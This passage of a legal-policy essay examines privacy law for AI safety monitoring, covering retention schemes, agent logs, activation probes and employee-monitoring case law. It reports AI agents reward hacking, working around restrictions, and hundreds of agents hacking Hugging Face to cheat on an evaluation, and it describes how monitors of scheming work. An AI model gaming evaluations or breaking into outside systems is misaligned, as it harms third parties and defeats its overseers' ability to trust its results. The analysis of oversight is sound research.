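Anthropic still monitors customers who have a zero data retention arrangement. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers and, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, can keep these customers' flagged conversations for up to two years. Customers who use Anthropic's file storage or batch processing give up zero retention for that data, and the arrangement is not available on consumer plans.

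In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be retained for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons: attackers may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, and espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

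Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August with a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Both systems store the history a monitor needs but leave the customer in control of it.

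| Arrangement | Where conversations are | Who can review a flagged conversation | What the AI company receives or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few approved reviewers | All conversations for 30 days; flagged ones for up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff | No human review by Anthropic required; general terms on flagged data still allow up to 2 years |
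| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff, who may share it with OpenAI | The category and severity of an alert; suspected child abuse images |

These systems show that a provider can look for misuse that develops slowly without keeping a readable archive itself. That weakens the argument that safety requires AI companies to store everyone's chats. But the evidence so far comes mainly from the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's central claim when the system was announced, because OpenAI had not yet published the technical details.

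The designs work best when the customer is honest. A bank wants to be alerted if someone has stolen an employee's password. The same alert would only have told the operator of the chikungunya platform, who used a zero-retention service to hide content, that the activity had been detected. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company can use its limited alert to decide whether to act against a customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes flags that go to the customer, but does not explain how Anthropic would stop a customer who was the attacker.

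Employees may also gain less privacy than their employers do, because a colleague reads their flagged chats instead of a stranger. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer read his private messages. The national courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring and its extent. A company that takes over reviewing flagged chats therefore needs to tell its staff what it may read.

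### Models on the user's own machine

When people run a model on their own computer, the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but cannot ban a user, look for patterns or correct a faulty classifier remotely. Skilled users who have the model's files can also remove the refusals.

Running a model locally does not guarantee secrecy either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines whether prompts remain in a computer's memory, whether chat applications save them to disk, and whether people who share a local system can learn each other's prompts. Its premise is that privacy depends on the surrounding software as well as on where the model runs.

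The more help attackers can get from local models, which run on their own computers, the less scanning online services does to prevent attacks. Yet the scanning intrudes just as much on ordinary users' privacy. A government would do better to justify monitoring by what hosted models can do that local ones can't, and to limit it to those capabilities.

### Are coded safety records still personal data?

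Providers often replace names with codes before they analyse or share data. The Court of Justice considered this practice in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the board could match the codes to people. Several participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

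The Court held that personal opinions are information about the person who expresses them. It also held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone in all circumstances. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But they were personal data for the board, which could identify the commenters and therefore had to name the recipients when it collected the comments.

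An AI company that stores a classifier score under "user 48213" instead of a name is still subject to data protection law if it holds the key linking that code to the person. The law may not apply to an outside auditor who receives such scores without the key, but the company would still have to tell users about the auditor in advance. Full chats are harder to treat as anonymous than scores because people mention their employers, towns and relatives in them.

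The ruling may help OpenAI's new design. If OpenAI learns only that someone at a large bank triggered a severe alert, and has no reasonable way to find out who, it can argue that the alert is not personal data in its hands. The argument fails if the alert carries an individual's account number that OpenAI can look up.

### Can a government order a provider to weaken these protections?

In *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging services to store everyone's communications for six months and records about them for a year. The law also required them to give the security services whatever was needed to decrypt messages. In 2017, the security services demanded help decrypting the messages of six Telegram users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, explaining that it could not decrypt those users' end-to-end encrypted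 chats without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained that the order threatened his own messages.

The court found a violation of the right to private life. It considered the obligation to decrypt disproportionate because complying would have weakened security for all users, including those who posed no threat. Investigators could look for methods without this effect. The court also objected to the blanket storage and to the security services' direct access without adequate safeguards. It held that generalised access to content on these terms impaired the essence of the right.

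This case would give an AI company a strong objection if a European government ordered it to open its sealed servers to the police. Changing the software for one suspect might change it for every user, as with Telegram. The case is a weaker precedent against an order to add a classifier that blocks dangerous answers and releases no text, because such an order gives no one the means to read conversations. Critics of client-side scanning would reply that software that searches messages for the state defeats the purpose of encryption even if the encryption stays intact. The Strasbourg court has not decided that question.

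Under *Podchasov*, a government could still require companies to store records or vet users for a model's most dangerous biology functions, because that would not weaken the encryption that protects other users. The judgment therefore does not give companies a right to offer every AI capability under complete secrecy.

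## Does monitoring the AI instead of its users avoid the conflict?

Scheming detection avoids most of the legal problems of misuse detection while developers test a model on invented data. The AI agent has no privacy rights, and a company can check whether it is misbehaving without knowing whether a user is planning a crime. Once an agent works for real people, however, a record of its actions also includes what they asked for and whose messages it opened. If those people are at work, employment law adds further restrictions.

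### What the monitor reads

Suppose an employee named Marta directs the customer-service mailbox agent. A customer writes that she missed a payment because of chemotherapy, and Marta's colleague Paul has already refused to cancel the late fee. The agent's chain of thought might include that the customer has cancer, that Paul's refusal looks wrong, and that Marta wants the case closed by Friday. It can also contain guesses that no person wrote down, such as that the customer sounds depressed.

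Such guesses may have the same legal status as stated facts. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name can count as processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the agent's guess could be health data under the GDPR.

The agent log records who gave each instruction, which letters the agent opened and where it sent any files. The Court considered a similar record in *Pankki S* (2023), after staff at a Finnish bank looked up the account of a customer who also worked there. He was entitled to know when and why they had consulted his data, but normally not who had done so, because the log also contained those employees' personal data. The customer with cancer could likewise ask when and why the agent opened her letter, and the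 company could usually leave Marta's name out of its answer.

A probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is pursuing a high score without doing the intended task.

In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues showed that an algorithm could reconstruct the exact input text from a language model's activations, even though activations look anonymous. For a developer that has the model, storing the activations from Marta's session is therefore legally close to storing the letter. A probe that checks the activations while the model runs and keeps only a score intrudes much less, since the model has to compute them anyway.

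The suspicion score describes the agent, but it becomes Marta's personal data if the company attaches it to her account and asks her to explain the session. Under *Nowak*, the case about exam papers, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

OpenAI uses all three kinds of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), after which people respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the probes run on every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, and that the later stages examine its reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than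 its predecessor's, which gives developers a reason to collect several kinds of evidence.

### Training runs and tests without real users

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Within external deployment, the law also distinguishes business customers from private users, because business customers have employees.

Monitoring AI during research raises the fewest legal problems. If a developer tests the agent on a mailbox of invented complaints, the GDPR does not protect the invented customers. The developer can record everything, keep it for years and let many researchers study it, as long as it handles the researchers' own names with care. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests that involve tools, so much of its most intensive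 monitoring affects hardly anyone's privacy.

Tests of the AI can still contain real people's data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some safety tests contain conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, and one alignment test simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. A developer that copies a real conversation into a test reuses personal data. In *Digi*, the case about the forgotten test database, the Court accepted that using customers' data to correct errors can be compatible with the company's original purpose for collecting it. But the developer would be safer if it rewrote the conversation so that nobody could recognise the people in it.

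An agent may also leave the test environment. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. The log of such a run can contain whatever the agents found in the other company's systems. The developer would have good reason to keep the log as evidence, but could no longer treat it as laboratory data.

### A developer's own agents

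When a developer's employees use an agent for their work, its logs record their working day. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitor received full conversations with its internal coding agents, including the employees' messages, the model's reasoning and tool outputs. It checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest-level alert, which covers coherent scheming.

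Moderate alerts were therefore rare, at fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. OpenAI argues that showing people only suspicious interactions limits the intrusion, but the software still processed nearly everything the employees typed.

A developer has strong grounds for this kind of monitoring. Its AI agents can reach company systems and sometimes the code for its safeguards. The GDPR's legitimate-interests test requires the danger to be real, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that it is. The developer can also tell its staff about the monitoring in advance, which is much harder to do for strangers whose letters an agent reads.

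But an investigation of an agent often leads back to a person. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's models were most likely to work around restrictions when the wording of a request encouraged it. In one case, OpenAI rewrote a developer prompt because the original had encouraged the behaviour. If a single employee had written that prompt, the log of the agent's misconduct would also have documented the employee's mistake.

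How quickly staff must respond to an alert affects who sees the log. OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That deadline justifies giving several people immediate access to the flagged session, but not letting them browse other sessions or keeping everyone's logs for months.

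### Business customers

When Marta's employer is a customer of the AI developer, the two companies are each the controller for their own use of her data. An alert from the developer may show her employer what she typed.

The developer can argue that monitoring the AI protects the people whose data the monitoring processes, an argument that is unavailable for most misuse detection. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure, and an agent that sends customer records to an unknown address is a security failure. After hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that the organisation responsible for the data must prove that its security was appropriate. A company that never checked what its agents did would struggle to do so.

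Article 32 lets the company choose its method, so it probably does not create a legal obligation to read agent logs, but it does strengthen the company's case for relying on legitimate interests. It also favours narrow checks. In the mailbox example, the destination and the type of file would be enough to raise an alarm, so the monitor could leave the letters unread until then.

Other methods depend on studying the user. OpenAI's method of spotting failures from users' reactions works even when the users have not noticed a problem. If a developer used this method on Marta's account, the developer would be analysing her irritation to assess the agent. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines confine the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban would therefore not cover analysis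 of her text, though the developer would still have to justify that analysis under the GDPR.

### The public

Private users give agents access to personal information that an employer would rarely see. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a person connects. These agents run on GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's monitoring of that model's tool use presumably covers them. An agent that organises a family's week could open a daughter's school report and a friend's message about his divorce. The monitor might process both to judge whether the agent behaved properly.

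The person who set up the agent can welcome this as protection. The daughter and the friend benefit too, but nobody gave them a choice. The GDPR also bans processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, and this rule is harder to satisfy for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent collects such data by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act does not adequately address agents that move personal data between private and professional settings.

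Monitoring a sample of agents' activity is enough to measure how often they scheme, but it would leave most users unprotected. Monitoring all of it is therefore easier to defend if the monitor can stop a harmful payment or deletion before it goes through.

A government that ordered such monitoring could argue that the DSA's ban on general monitoring does not apply, because the order concerns a machine's conduct, not information users supply. This argument is plausible for a duty to check an agent's payments and deletions, but weak for a duty to examine every letter and photograph the agent opens, since users or their correspondents supplied them. Cost could also matter. The Court of Justice counted the expense of the Belgian copyright filter against it, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

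### What workplace law requires

The leading European case on monitoring staff is *Bărbulescu v Romania*. Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned private use of its equipment. In 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with 45 pages of them, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that employers may monitor staff, but held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private life at work to nothing. It told national courts to examine six factors, which would apply to Marta roughly as follows.

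| Factor | Marta's agent |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | A notice about "AI safety" is too vague if reviewers may read her instructions |
| Extent of the monitoring | Checking where files go intrudes less than reading every prompt; the duration and the number of readers also matter |
| Legitimate reasons | A known risk of data leaks is a good reason, but reading content needs a weightier one than checking traffic |
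| Milder methods | Blocking unknown outside addresses might prevent the same leak |
| Consequences for the employee | Correcting the agent does her little harm; dismissal does her a great deal |
| Safeguards | The employer should not open the content unless it warned her beforehand that it might |

#### Germany

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, through laws or collective agreements. These rules must contain suitable safeguards for workers' dignity and rights, particularly when they concern monitoring systems.

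The Court of Justice interpreted this condition strictly in Case C-34/21 (2023). During the pandemic, schools in the German state of Hesse livestreamed lessons. The education ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent but did not ask the teachers, whose staff council objected. The ministry relied on a state law that allowed employers to process staff data when necessary for the employment relationship. The Court held that a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions is not a "more specific" rule, and that national courts must disregard it unless it qualifies as a legal basis under another part of the GDPR.

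Germany's federal law contains a nearly identical clause, so an employer cannot safely rely on it alone to justify agent logs. The employer needs one of the GDPR's ordinary grounds or an agreement with real safeguards. In *K GmbH* (2024), a case about moving staff records to a cloud system, the Court added that such agreements must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, including necessity. A works council (the employees' elected representatives) therefore cannot waive those protections on employees' behalf.

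German works councils also have a right of co-determination over technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this right to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers an agent log that links instructions to employees. If the employer and the works council cannot agree on the use of the log, a conciliation committee decides, and the employer may not introduce it in the meantime.

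This right depends on what the employer can see. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer had no access to their chats. An employer could therefore reduce the conflict by having an outside reviewer keep the logs and report only on the agent. The works council would still want to know whether managers could obtain the logs on request.

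#### France and the idea of permanent surveillance

French law requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds that companies with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. It reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method exists. In December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000, partly for using software that recorded employees' idle periods and took regular screenshots of their work.

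A monitor that runs whenever an agent works is permanent in one sense. The employer's best answer is that it monitors the agent continuously and looks at the employee only after an alert. This answer is much weaker if the employee does nearly all their work through agents and managers can open the logs at any time.

#### The duty to inform workers under the AI Act

Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. For systems that assess workers, the duty starts in December 2027. The mailbox agent is not normally high-risk.

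A system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour is high-risk, but one that evaluates only the agent is not high-risk for that reason. If Marta's employer began using the monitor's scores to assess her, the system would probably become high-risk. The employer could also take on a provider's much heavier duties under Article 25 of the AI Act, because it would have changed the system's purpose. Employers cannot keep agent monitoring secret until the later start date, because the GDPR and national law already require notice.

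#### New York and Ontario

North American rules focus more on notice. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, telephone or internet use. The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of traffic, that do not target a particular person, and that serve only to maintain or protect a computer system. Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but the policy gives employees no new right to refuse monitoring.

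### Is it surveillance to watch a machine?

New York's exemption reflects the view that protecting a computer system is different from watching its users. Supporters of scheming detection can add that if the agent sent the customer file without Marta's instruction, the log may be her only proof that she did not do it. The reviewer is looking for a fault in the software, and most employees will never come to the reviewer's attention.

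German law starts instead from what a device can record about people. Canale and Soulis apply the same approach to their own software, which looks for unapproved AI agents on employees' computers. It scans once an hour and reads no content, yet they regard it as a monitoring device and warn that its findings can add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. An agent log is far more detailed. If an employee gives an agent 80 instructions a day, the log will hold 17,600 timestamped instructions after a working year of 220 days.

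The German approach is more convincing on whether privacy law should apply, because an employee can't tell why a manager has opened a log. The cameras in the Bucharest flats were aimed at burglars, but data protection law still protected the resident they filmed. The purpose matters when the employer has to justify the monitoring. An employer that only wants to correct the agent, and keeps to that purpose, has a much better case than one that wants to measure its staff.

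### May a company use the logs against people?

The GDPR lets a company use data for a new purpose if the person consents, a suitable law allows it, or the new purpose is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, Article 6(4) requires the company to consider how closely the two purposes are connected, the context in which the data was collected, its sensitivity, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Using a log to correct the agent easily passes this test, but disciplining an employee is a more distant purpose with severe consequences.

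Suppose a reviewer looks into why the agent deleted several complaints, and finds that Marta told it to delete them before an audit. Courts have reached different results in comparable cases:

- In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected evidence from a keylogger, a program that had recorded everything a web developer typed. The records suggested that he had done private work in office hours, but the employer had installed the program without a concrete suspicion.
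- In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the Strasbourg court accepted hidden cameras that had filmed supermarket cashiers stealing. The managers had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large and the filming lasted ten days. The slightest suspicion would not have been enough.
- In 2023 the German court allowed an employer to rely on footage from a visible camera at a factory gate against a worker accused of claiming pay for a shift he had not worked. It held that even a breach of data protection law does not normally exclude such evidence of deliberate misconduct.

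An agent log records activity in detail, like the keylogger, but if the employer has announced it, it is also open, like the gate camera. If an employer investigating the agent came across deliberate wrongdoing by an employee, it could probably use the log as evidence. Its case would be much weaker if it had searched everyone's logs for misconduct.

| New use of the log | Likely position in the EU |
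|---|---|
| Correct the agent or its instructions | Within the original purpose |
| Ask the employee what an instruction meant | Usually acceptable, after clear notice |
| Dismiss an employee for serious, deliberate wrongdoing found by chance | Possible, depending on national law |
| Rank employees by speed or output | A separate purpose, hard to reconcile with the first |
| Report a customer's threat to someone's life | Allowed, and sometimes compulsory |
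| Report a customer's suspected fraud | Doubtful without a legal duty |

The distinction between the last two cases matters when a reviewer at the AI company finds that the customer was dishonest, not the agent. If the log shows a plan to hurt someone, the rules on reporting threats apply regardless of why the company opened the log. If it shows that the customer's managers told the agent to backdate invoices, the AI company can stop serving the customer but, after the Meta ruling, would find it hard to justify voluntarily giving the log to the police.

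Outsiders may also demand the logs. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a client wanted a Swedish builder's staff register, which the builder kept for tax inspections, as evidence in a dispute over the hours worked. The Court of Justice held that a judge may order disclosure, but must weigh the workers' interests and consider measures such as concealing their names. A company therefore cannot promise its staff that nobody will use the logs for another purpose.

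### Keeping safety logs separate from discipline

Aviation offers a model for limiting reuse. Under a 2014 EU regulation, airlines and authorities collect reports of safety incidents to prevent accidents, and may not use them to assign blame. Employers may not penalise staff because of these reports, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. The rule exists because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. Employees who expect their prompts to be used against them have a similar motive to switch to an unapproved AI tool, which would leave the employer with no log.

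No equivalent law covers AI agents, but an employer could adopt much of the model in a works agreement or internal policy:

- The log shows a code instead of the employee's name, and someone outside the reviewing team holds the key.
- Alerts go to the people responsible for the agent, never to the employee's manager.
- Reviewers open only the flagged session, and the system records each time they do so.
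- They may reveal a name only with a written reason, such as an immediate danger or documented suspicion of serious wrongdoing, and a data protection officer or employee representative approves the step except in an emergency.
- The company produces no statistics on individual employees from the logs.
- It deletes unflagged sessions within days or weeks, and removes names from any incident it keeps for testing future monitors.

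OpenAI tests its monitoring system partly on recorded incidents. The last safeguard would not prevent such testing, because a developer needs to know what the agent did but rarely needs to know who was using it.

An AI company should put the same limits in its contracts, because otherwise a customer could ask for its employees' logs and use them however it liked. No general federal law in the United States restricts the reuse of such data, but a published promise has legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about it.

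In the factory case, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council cannot agree to stop a court from considering evidence. Deleting unneeded logs on schedule therefore protects employees better than a written promise not to use them.
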